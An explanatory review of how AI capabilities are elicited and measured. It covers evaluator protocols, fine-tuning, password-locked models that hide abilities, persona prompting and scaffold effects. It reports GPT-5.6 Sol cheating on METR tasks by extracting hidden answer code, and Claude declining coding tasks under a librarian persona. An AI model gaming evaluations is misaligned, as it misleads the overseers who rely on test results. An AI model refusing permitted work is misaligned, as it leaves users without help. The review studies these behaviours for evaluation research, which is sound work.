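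METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a newer set of checks. A METR researcher ran two models in commercial programming scaffolds and read transcripts of tasks on which they did much worse than in METR's own scaffolds. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so he rescored those runs. He also suspected that one of the models, Claude Opus 4.5, had too few tokens to work with, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result, which made that explanation unlikely.

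The other model, GPT-5, still sometimes behaved like an assistant in a conversation. At the end of many runs it wrote a short report and offered to do more if the user wanted, although the test was automatic and had no user. The researcher thought the lack of dialogue might be moving the model away from its usual conditions. The offer came at the end of these runs, but a model that stopped halfway through to make it would fail the task.

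By mid-2026, METR also had to deal with successes that might not count because the model had cheated. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

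The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It added that the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

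A run in which the model cheats is little evidence of whether it could have solved the task honestly. METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on evidence from outside its own test, namely other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Neither of these 2026 posts sorts failures into spurious, real and tradeoff. METR clearly still looks for faults before counting a failure, whether or not it uses the original categories.

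### The UK AI Security Institute's protocol

The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has its own protocol. Its techniques include better prompts, tools and scaffolds, as well as choosing the best of several replies and having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that researchers often apply such techniques inconsistently, and that what works for one model or task may not work for another. The institute therefore wrote a checklist for its own teams.

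The first part of the checklist covers experimental design. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They also make sure that no test answers have leaked into the elicitation material, and consider whether their development tasks differ from the test tasks.

Another part covers shared records, in which researchers report results in a standard format and include methods that didn't work. Reporting those methods saves colleagues from repeating them and shows how many prompts the researchers tried before one worked.

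The rest covers how to write prompts and build scaffolds. Researchers fix glaring failures, check that the model can use its tools properly, and go through the prompting techniques that could help, including chain of thought. UK AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and treats some of this advice as norms that will change with experience.

Reading transcripts is one way to find egregious failures. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analysed 6,390 transcripts from the institute's tests and found quality problems, including refusals and faulty tool use. A table of scores would have shown these runs only as failures.

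UK AISI also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of attacker, with different levels of skill with models, knowledge of the subject and computing power. This suggests that how much effort is enough depends on the attacker being considered. If two engineers fail to bring out an ability in a week, that is good evidence that an attacker with similar skills would also fail in a week, but much weaker evidence that a well-funded group would fail in a year.

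### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

Fine-tuning trains a model further and changes its weights, so it can remove a refusal, teach an output format or weaken the habit of waiting for a user, even when no instruction does so reliably. It is also a different method from prompting, which matters when earlier prompts may all have failed for the same reason.

After all five of her methods failed, the evaluator who had allowed a 30% chance that no such method could work still thought it 26% likely that the model had the ability. Another failure with a sixth method of the same kind would lower this only to 25%. If she instead fine-tunes the model and it still fails, her estimate drops to about 7%, assuming that fine-tuning would reveal the ability 80% of the time if it were present, whatever the reason for the earlier failures.

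A success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model the skill. Suppose a model fails to balance chemical equations. If it succeeds after training on 100 examples that show how to format an answer but contain no equations, it could probably balance equations all along. If it needs 50,000 solved equations, it may have learned the method from them.

METR distinguishes spurious failures from real ones. A relatively small amount of training data can fix a spurious failure, but after a real failure, it is unclear whether the model can easily learn the skill. METR's guidelines forbid training on solutions to the test tasks, because a model could then pass from memory.

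Evaluators can also look for signs of teaching by fine-tuning a model on one kind of task and testing it on another that needs the same ability, or by giving the same training to a weaker model as a control. There may be no sharp boundary between teaching an ability and drawing out one the model already has, though, since a model that already knows some chemistry will learn the rest from fewer examples.

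For some decisions, it matters little whether training revealed an ability or created it. If thieves could steal a model's weights and train them for a few days, the company needs to know what the model could do afterwards. But someone who wants to know what the present model can do with a better prompt has to distinguish abilities that training revealed from those it created.

### Testing the methods on hidden abilities

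The Bayesian calculation requires knowing how often a method reveals an ability that is present. Researchers can investigate this by giving a model an ability, hiding it, and seeing which methods bring it back. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) did this with models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Models like these, which researchers deliberately give a problem in order to study it, are called "model organisms".

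Some of the models were ordinary password-locked models. In others, the researchers hid abilities using a new method they developed from circuit-breaking, which interferes with a model's internal activations to block certain outputs. These models resisted elicitation better. The researchers then compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning as ways to elicit the hidden abilities.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning where possible.

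An evaluator who relied on prompts would have reached the right conclusion about multiple-choice questions and the wrong one about programming. The chance that a method reveals an ability therefore depends on the task and on what is keeping the ability from appearing, as well as on the method itself, so a method with a good record on one kind of test may not do as well on another.

The researchers hid these abilities on purpose, and an ability that nobody hid might be easier or harder to find. Researchers can use models of this kind to measure how often a method misses an ability, but not how often fine-tuning creates one that was absent. To measure the second rate, they would need to apply the same fine-tuning to models known to lack the ability.

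In 2024, METR had suggested but not required a similar check. Evaluators could run their whole procedure on a password-locked model and see whether the lock affected the final score.

### What evaluators have access to

The access a developer grants limits which methods outside evaluators can use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to the model.

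| Access | What evaluators can do | Examples of methods it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning | New wording, solved examples, repeated runs, scaffolds |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations | Measuring how probable a correct answer was, even if the model did not write it |
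| White-box | Examine the whole model and fine-tune it | Fine-tuning, steering, searching for knowledge in the activations |

An evaluator with black-box access may be unable to get below the 23% in the earlier calculation, however many prompts she tries, because she can't use the method that could settle the question. Developers can reduce this problem without sharing the weights by offering a version of the model without trained refusals or by letting evaluators fine-tune the model through an interface.

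Charnock and colleagues also consider how much information and time evaluators have. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR designed its example protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. A week may be enough to discover that a model is using its tools badly, but not to fix the problem and run all the tests again.

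Giving evaluators more access creates risks for developers, because evaluators could leak trade secrets or misuse a model that lacks safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies could probably manage these risks with technical controls and with measures that other industries already use for outside inspections. They propose three levels of access to clarify the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

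Access has improved in some cases. When METR evaluated o1, it did not even have the tool formats. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model that METR describes as "railfree", the model's full reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. But this evaluation was done under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR wrote that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review.

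Outside evaluators may also have to trust a developer's account of how it elicited a model's abilities. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about its elicitation. If those assertions were wrong, METR's conclusion could be wrong too, even if METR made no mistakes in its own tests.

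## Whether a persona changes ability or only manner

Many people begin a prompt with a line such as "You are an expert mathematician". If that line makes a chat model solve problems it would otherwise fail, an evaluator who leaves it out will underestimate the model. If the line only changes how the model writes, a failure without it is as informative as a failure with it.

Researchers can find out by running the same questions twice, with prompts that differ only in the persona text. Suppose that out of $n$ questions, the model gets $b$ right only with the persona and $c$ right only without it. The change in accuracy is then

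$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}.$$

The persona text doesn't alter the weights, so "changing ability" means changing which questions the model gets right. If a persona does this, $b$ and $c$ should differ by more than chance, and the difference should fit the character. For example, a mathematician persona should gain more on algebra than a historian persona. If a persona changes only manner, the answers may become longer or more technical, but $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. Neither has to be zero, because almost any change of wording changes some answers.

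### Early experiments

The best-known early result involved no explicit persona. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on code from GitHub, wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), larger versions wrote more correct code after both clean and buggy prompts, but the gap between the two grew with size. In the training data, buggy code tends to come before more buggy code, so a better predictor may imitate the bugs more closely. The clean prompts showed that Codex could write better code than it did after buggy ones.

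Imitating a careless programmer is only one possible explanation for Codex's behavior. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four small models half-finished programs. On one set of problems, the models' first attempts passed the tests 41% to 55% of the time. After the researchers made small changes that could cause bugs, the pass rate fell to between 0.5% and 3.1%. The models often wrote the same completion as before, which no longer suited the altered code. This suggests that they overlooked the change rather than imitated a careless programmer.

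*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested Vicuna-13B, a small chat model, on multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers asked it, "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" The model did better as an expert in the relevant field than as an expert in an unrelated one. The researchers compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D, so a more learned tone could not have raised the score.

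They also had the model choose repeatedly between two options with unknown average rewards. It earned less when playing a two- or four-year-old than when playing a thirteen- or twenty-year-old, and its rewards stopped rising with the persona's age at about 20. Its scores as a young child therefore understated what the same weights could do.

However, the exam experiment had no run without a persona, as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas*. The right expert persona may have helped, or the wrong one may have done harm. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) included a run without a persona in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a persona to the system prompt did not improve performance.

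### Three criteria for a persona

Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked what a persona ought to do, and then measured how often it did so.

| Criterion | Expected result | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise advantage | An expert in the task does at least as well as the model without a persona | The expert's score minus the score without a persona |
| Robustness | An irrelevant detail makes no difference | The lowest score with any irrelevant detail, minus the score without a persona |
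| Fidelity | More relevant expertise or more education brings a higher score | The correlation between the expected and actual ranking of personas |

The study tested nine open chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in all. The tasks covered factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and every question had a checkable answer.

Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B had the best results. Experts in a moderately narrow field, such as ancient history, raised its score on 37% of tasks and never significantly lowered it. With experts in a very narrow field, such as Minoan civilization, Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

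Irrelevant details did more damage. The researchers told the models, for instance, that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favorite color was green. These details significantly affected performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail, usually for the worse. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

The robustness measure uses the worst result from twelve names or six colors, which exaggerates harm for the same reason that picking the best of twenty prompts exaggerates ability. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues also fitted a regression to the results for all the personas, and names and colors still lowered scores on average, so the harm isn't just a result of picking the worst case.

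The same analysis suggests that relevant expertise has only a small effect. Each step up in the persona's education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, each step up in specialization by 0.8, and each step closer to the right field by 0.2. On many tasks, expert personas from the right field, a neighboring field and an unrelated field all scored about the same. If an expert persona gave a model much better access to its knowledge of a subject, the choice of subject should have mattered more.

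Since even mentioning a favorite color can lower a score, some of the effect of any persona probably comes from the extra text. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, controlled for this by having GPT-4 write paraphrases of "helpful assistant" and using those as personas too. These all describe the same character, so any difference between their scores measures sensitivity to wording.

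Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas improve results on tasks that depend on alignment training and worsen them on tasks that require recalling knowledge. For one small reasoning model, an expert prompt lowered one score from 55.7 to 36.0, but a condition labeled "random prompting" lowered it to 35.8. The persona's expertise therefore probably did not cause the loss.

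### Expert style in longer answers

Multiple-choice scores don't measure how deep or readable an answer is. For *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question under four conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told which prompt had produced it.

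| Prompt | Expert depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Role found by text similarity | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.35 |
| Role picked by another model from a shortlist | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

The averages hardly differ because the gain in depth and the loss of clarity nearly cancel out. Accuracy barely changed, which fits the view that personas mainly affect manner. The last kind of prompt scored slightly higher than no role when someone wanted advice, for example about chest pain (4.40 against 4.38), but lower when someone wanted a concept explained (4.32 against 4.44).

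The ratings came from a single judge, which scored accuracy without checking the answers against a key. Xiao and colleagues also found that the prompts with a retrieved role produced much longer answers, full of caveats and technical terms that a judge may mistake for expertise.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) dealt with some of these problems. The researchers took real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role, and made a second version of each request without the role. Both versions contained the same rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly eight sentences or using no commas. Eight models answered both versions, and a simulated user continued each conversation for three to five turns.

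The persona raised the score for expert depth in seven of the eight models. The gain was 18 to 20 percentage points for four Qwen3.5 models, 11 for Gemini 3 Flash, 8 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no change. The main judge was a Qwen3.5 model, which may have favored the Qwen models, but judges from three other companies also found a gain in a sample of 200 pairs. The gain remained after the researchers adjusted for length, and three human raters mostly agreed with the main judge on depth. Different judges disagreed about whether personas helped or hurt factual correctness.

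One pair of answers shows that "depth" can mean more than vocabulary. The user wanted a programming framework for detecting and preventing sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction method. When the request added "as a data scientist", the model also warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The model presumably already had this knowledge, since the added words contain no medical information. This is a single example that the researchers chose as an illustration, but the persona clearly affected which facts the user received.

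The same personas made all eight models worse at following the checkable rules, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Judges' preferences could not have affected this result, and answer length did not explain it. Compliance fell more for rules about the content of the answer than for rules about its outer format. The models had followed many of these rules without a persona, so personas that people use to get better work made the models fail at something they could do.

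### The librarian who would not write code

A persona can also lower a score by making the model decline the task. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 12 programming tasks, with five runs for each combination of model, task and persona. Three of the four system prompts were short biographies of Maya, an engineer who liked orderly structure; Ron, an engineer who liked short code; and Linnea, a research librarian. The researchers included Linnea only as a control, to test the effect of a biography of similar length that was unrelated to engineering.

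| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.8: share of tests passed | GPT-5.5: share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Maya | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Ron | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Linnea | 0.67 | 0.95 |

With the librarian prompt, 55 of Claude's 60 replies included a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer". Twelve contained no code, and one offered to find the user three books and a database tutorial instead. The prompt had not told Claude to refuse or to express doubt. GPT-5.5 received the same biography and wrote the code without disclaimers.

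An average score combines two quantities, how often the model attempts the task and how well it does when it tries:

$$\text{average score} = P(\text{attempt}) \times (\text{average score of attempts}).$$

As the librarian, Claude wrote code in 48 of 60 replies. The other 12 were refusals and scored zero, so the replies with code must have averaged about 0.84. If they had averaged 0.92, as Claude did without a persona, the overall score would have been about 0.74. The refusals therefore account for roughly 18 of the 25 points that Claude lost, and weaker code accounts for the other 7. This split is approximate because the refused tasks may have been harder or easier than average.

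The refusals are not evidence of whether Claude can program. By METR's criteria they would be spurious failures, since anyone could notice them and a different system prompt would prevent them. The lower score on the remaining 48 replies is harder to interpret, because the librarian may have written worse code or may have tried less hard.

Both models passed nearly every test without a persona, so the experiment could not have shown much benefit from any persona. Salomon and colleagues also decided to count disclaimers and refusals only after seeing them. With only 12 tasks, the two models did not differ statistically significantly in how personas affected correctness once the analysis allowed for variation between tasks. The disclaimers are still hard to dismiss, because most replies to each of the 12 tasks contained one.

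### Training that makes personas matter less

If GPT-5.5 can ignore a librarian's biography, its training may be the reason. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduces the effect of personas, because it rewards correct answers whatever their style.

They first compared public models on 500 competition mathematics problems with 16 personas, including a physics professor, a carpenter, a kindergartener and a "dumb" character. Their measure of stability divides the accuracy of the worst persona by that of the best:

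$$\text{stability} = \frac{\min_p a_p}{\max_p a_p}.$$

A value of 1 means the persona made no difference. Qwen3 8B scored 0.96 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.71. Llama was not trained with rewards of this kind. Qwen3 8B was not directly trained with them either, but it learned from the output of larger models that were. The two families also differ in many other ways. Larger models were generally more stable too, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.93.

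In an idealized version of the training, rewards multiply the odds of a correct answer by a constant factor. If the factor is 9, personas that start at 30% and 50% accuracy rise to 79% and 90%, and stability rises from 0.60 to 0.88. The gap narrows because the weaker persona has more room to improve. The training helps only personas that appear in it and are at least sometimes right.

Oh and colleagues then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same school mathematics problems in different ways, which is a fairer test than comparing different companies' models. The table shows the results on the competition problems and, from a separate test, a rating of how well the model stays in character.

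| Further training | Accuracy with worst persona | Accuracy with best persona | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 3.19 |
| Imitating written solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 2.53 |
| Rewards for correct answers, no personas | 34.0% | 49.6% | 3.06 |
| Rewards for correct answers, with varied personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 3.41 |

Rewards alone raised both scores but narrowed the gap between them by less than two points. On easy programming problems, rewards made the model slightly less stable. Imitation narrowed the gap far more, largely because the best persona's score fell. The evidence that rewards alone protect a model from the effects of personas is therefore weak.

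Adding varied personas to the training worked much better, even though the test used different ones. The model stayed in character more consistently and lost less accuracy with its worst persona. It could evidently adopt a character's manner while adopting less of the character's incompetence.

Stability is a drawback if a model achieves it by ignoring the persona. Another model compared Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Qwen3 32B when each played a kindergartener. It rated Llama more childlike in 50% of cases and Qwen in only 33%.

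### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from treating helpful and limiting personas alike. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.8% as a mathematics expert, 72.6% as a carpenter and 67.5% as the "dumb" character. A prompt can tell a model to leave out what it knows or to decline a task, but it can't add knowledge to the weights. An expert persona helps only if the model wasn't already using what it knows. Because a post-trained Assistant is already trained to answer correctly, a limiting persona can lower its scores much more than an expert persona can raise them.

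The answer to a short factual question is also either right or wrong, with little the model could leave out, which may be why Zheng and colleagues found no gain. A request for a treatment plan leaves more room for choice in what to include, so a persona can change the content of the answer without adding to the model's knowledge. Judges notice this extra content, but they may also reward a confident specialist's tone, so only part of the larger gains in the experiments with judges is clearly real.

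Another possible cause is the move from base models to chat models. Post-training should weaken the effect of hints more than the effect of explicit instructions to play someone. The buggy prompts given to Codex were hints, and Linnea's biography was close to an instruction. But none of these experiments gave the same personas to a base model and to the chat model built from it, so they can't confirm this explanation.

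Current evidence suggests that when a chat model fails a test with clear right answers, the lack of a prompt line telling it that it is an expert is rarely a good explanation. An unsuitable persona in the system prompt is a much better explanation.

### An experiment that could settle most of the dispute

Nobody seems to have run a large paired test on frontier models with problems hard enough to show a gain. The problems would need to be new and automatically checkable, and the models should solve about half of them without a persona. Each model would answer every problem with each of these system prompts:

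- no persona
- several paraphrases of "helpful assistant"
- neutral text as long as the longest persona
- an expert in the right field
- an expert in an unrelated field
- a limiting persona, such as the librarian
- the same limiting persona, with an instruction to attempt every task as well as possible

Testing several wordings of each persona would keep the result from depending on one phrase that happens to work well. The reasoning effort, tools and token limits should stay the same throughout. The researchers would record separately whether the model adopted the persona, whether it attempted the problem and whether its answer was right.

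The test would have to be large. Suppose a persona changes whether the answer is right on 20% of the problems, in one direction or the other, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a net change of two percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about

$$n \approx \frac{0.20 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}900$$

problems for each comparison, and more if they make many comparisons. On the same assumptions, a test with 100 problems would miss even a ten-point gain about 40% of the time.

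If the right expert beats the paraphrases, the neutral text and the wrong expert on new problems, expert personas change what a model gets right. If all of these conditions score within a point or so of each other but the answers differ in style, expert personas mostly change manner. If the added instruction restores both the attempts and the accuracy under the limiting persona, that persona had only kept the model from using an ability it still had. If the model then attempts everything but still makes more mistakes, the persona is affecting how the model solves the problems.

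## How far wording, settings and scaffolds change scores

Besides changing the persona, an evaluator can reword the question, let the model reason for longer, or put it in a different scaffold. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score she measures and the score that better elicitation would reach. If this gap is still large in models already trained to follow instructions and use tools, a low score is weak evidence that the model can't do the task until someone has searched for a better setup, but if the gap is now small, an ordinary careful test is nearly enough to judge what the model can do.

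### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR tried to measure how much the developer's post-training contributed to a model's performance as an agent and how much an outside team could add. (An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it act in steps.) The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, faulty servers to repair, and difficult science questions that the agent could research on the web.

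METR first tested the base model of GPT-4 in a scaffold that could only run commands and Python code, then tested two later releases in the same scaffold. Next, it kept the June 2023 release and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing and editing files. In the final version, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked the best one.

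| Model | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, base model | Simple | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | METR's best | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error are independent, the margin on the difference is $\sqrt{6^2 + 6^2} \approx 8.5$ points, so the result is compatible with both no gain and a 16-point gain. METR took the result as tentative evidence that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once a developer has trained the model competently for such work, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

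Making the agent worse was easier than improving it. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

METR said its estimates might be too high because it chose tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, which probably exaggerates the differences between them, and spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. The estimates might also be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface and left many obvious techniques untried. Dangerous abilities may also be further from what OpenAI had trained the model to do, which would leave more room to improve them.

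*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, cites METR's 2024 work as showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than a change of model version. If it means this experiment, the results don't support the claim. Even if OpenAI's post-training counts as elicitation, its effect was only comparable to that of a new generation of model, and METR's own elicitation had a much smaller effect.

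### Wording and format

Some formatting choices don't change a prompt's meaning, such as whether "Question:" or "QUESTION -" comes before each question. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied such choices in few-shot prompts for several open models. With LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from Meta, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The sensitivity remained with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning.

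Some of the difference in scores between prompts is always luck. In the earlier example of 20 equally good prompts and 100 questions, the best and worst scores would differ by about 19 points on average. Luck of that size can't explain a 76-point difference, so format clearly mattered in some cases. But 76 points is an extreme case and a poor guide to the typical effect.

Sclar and colleagues also found that a format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose one model scores 70% with colons and 55% with dashes, while a second scores 60% with colons and 65% with dashes. An evaluator who uses colons for both will rank the first model higher, and one who uses dashes will rank the second higher.

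The models in that study are long out of date. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that being polite to a model sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, as did restricting the form of its answers, and that the effect on a particular question was hard to predict. Such effects can be large on single questions and still cancel out over a whole benchmark. If adding "please" corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, the total score stays the same.

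Meincke and colleagues add that the standard for passing matters a great deal. For instance, a model that answers a question correctly in 70 of 100 runs passes if most runs must be right but fails if all of them must be.

The persona experiments also suggest that chat models are still somewhat sensitive to wording. Adding an irrelevant name or favorite color to the prompt could lower an open model's score on a task by almost 30 points, although calling the model an expert usually helped little. Nobody seems to have repeated the test of prompt formats on the frontier models of 2026, so it isn't clear how sensitive they still are.

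### Sampling settings and repeated runs

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compares how developers tested their open reasoning models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a high-school mathematics competition. The developers used different software, temperatures, top-p values, length limits and numbers of answers per problem. At a top-p of 0.95, the software samples only from the likeliest tokens, keeping just enough of them to cover 95% of the probability. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, the study found that such choices could change which model ranked highest, as could the prompt format, the hardware and the random seed, which fixes the sequence of random draws.

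On a test with only 30 problems, luck can easily look like an effect of the prompt. Suppose a model always solves ten problems, never solves another ten, and solves each of the remaining ten half the time. An evaluator runs it once with an old prompt and once with a new one that makes no difference. About half the time, the two scores will differ by at least two problems, or 6.7 percentage points. If she averages 64 answers per problem, as DeepSeek did for one of its models, the standard deviation of a score falls from 5.3 points to 0.7.

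An evaluator usually can't avoid run-to-run variation by fixing the seed. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek do not offer a seed setting through their public interfaces. Even when a provider accepts a seed, a change to its computers can alter the output. The evaluator therefore has to measure the variation by running the test repeatedly.

Most of these settings make a score less certain without consistently lowering it. Length limits are an exception. *ReasonBENCH* adopted limits of 200 to 800 tokens from earlier work but had to raise them so that newer models could finish their answers.

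### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say whether ten extra points on a mathematics test are worth more than ten on a translation test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ reaches a higher score when someone adds a technique such as chain of thought. Let $C'$ be the training compute that a similar model would need to reach the same score without the technique. Then

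$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model on grade-school word problems by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both on the same number of tokens, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. Chain of thought therefore improved the score more than using about nine times as much training compute did.

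When no larger model matches the improved score, researchers can estimate the gain by assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If $R$ times the compute adds $G$ points and the technique adds $g$ points, the technique is equivalent to multiplying compute by $R^{g/G}$. In one of the studies that Davidson and colleagues used, 200 times the compute added 20 points and a better way of checking solutions added 8, so the better checking was equivalent to $200^{8/20} \approx 8$ times the compute.

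Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain of more than a factor of 5, and some had more than 20. These figures are mostly lower bounds, so the actual gains may be larger. The gains also varied a lot between tasks. Adding solved examples to the prompt gave a gain of about 2 on two tests and more than 26 on another. Toolformer, a model trained to use several tools, had a gain of more than 20 on factual questions but no significant gain on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

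Davidson and colleagues warn that individual estimates are unreliable. They took the results from papers by other researchers, who may have favored tests on which their new technique does well. The largest PaLM model was also undertrained for its size, which exaggerates the benefit of chain of thought. Data from more recent models gave much lower estimates. A gain can be high just because extra training compute hardly helps with the task. The measure is meaningless for many agent tasks, because no model could do them without a scaffold.

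Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applies the same measure to models trained to reason. It estimates a gain of about a factor of 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 100. It also compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and estimates that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so each contributed a factor of about 3 if the total is 10. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Epoch AI inferred from Anthropic's description. About a tenth of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement.

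These results suggest that an evaluator who turns reasoning off, or sets it too low, can underestimate a model considerably.

Neither estimate shows how the gap has changed over time. Eli and Joel, who worked with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extend the 2023 survey to measure a trend but concluded there was not enough data.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

The clearest recent evidence that a scaffold can still make a large difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses.

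In the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in its notes and carries them through the game. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, it replaces earlier parts with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
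| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The gap between the two harnesses ranged from 36 points at maximum reasoning effort to more than 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort changed scores greatly in the Standard harness but very little in the other, so an evaluator who tested only one harness would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about its effect. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, by about a third at the maximum.

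OpenAI had described the likely cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

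OpenAI had trained Sol to work with access to its earlier reasoning. When OpenAI kept that reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores and in promoting its own interface, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same pattern.

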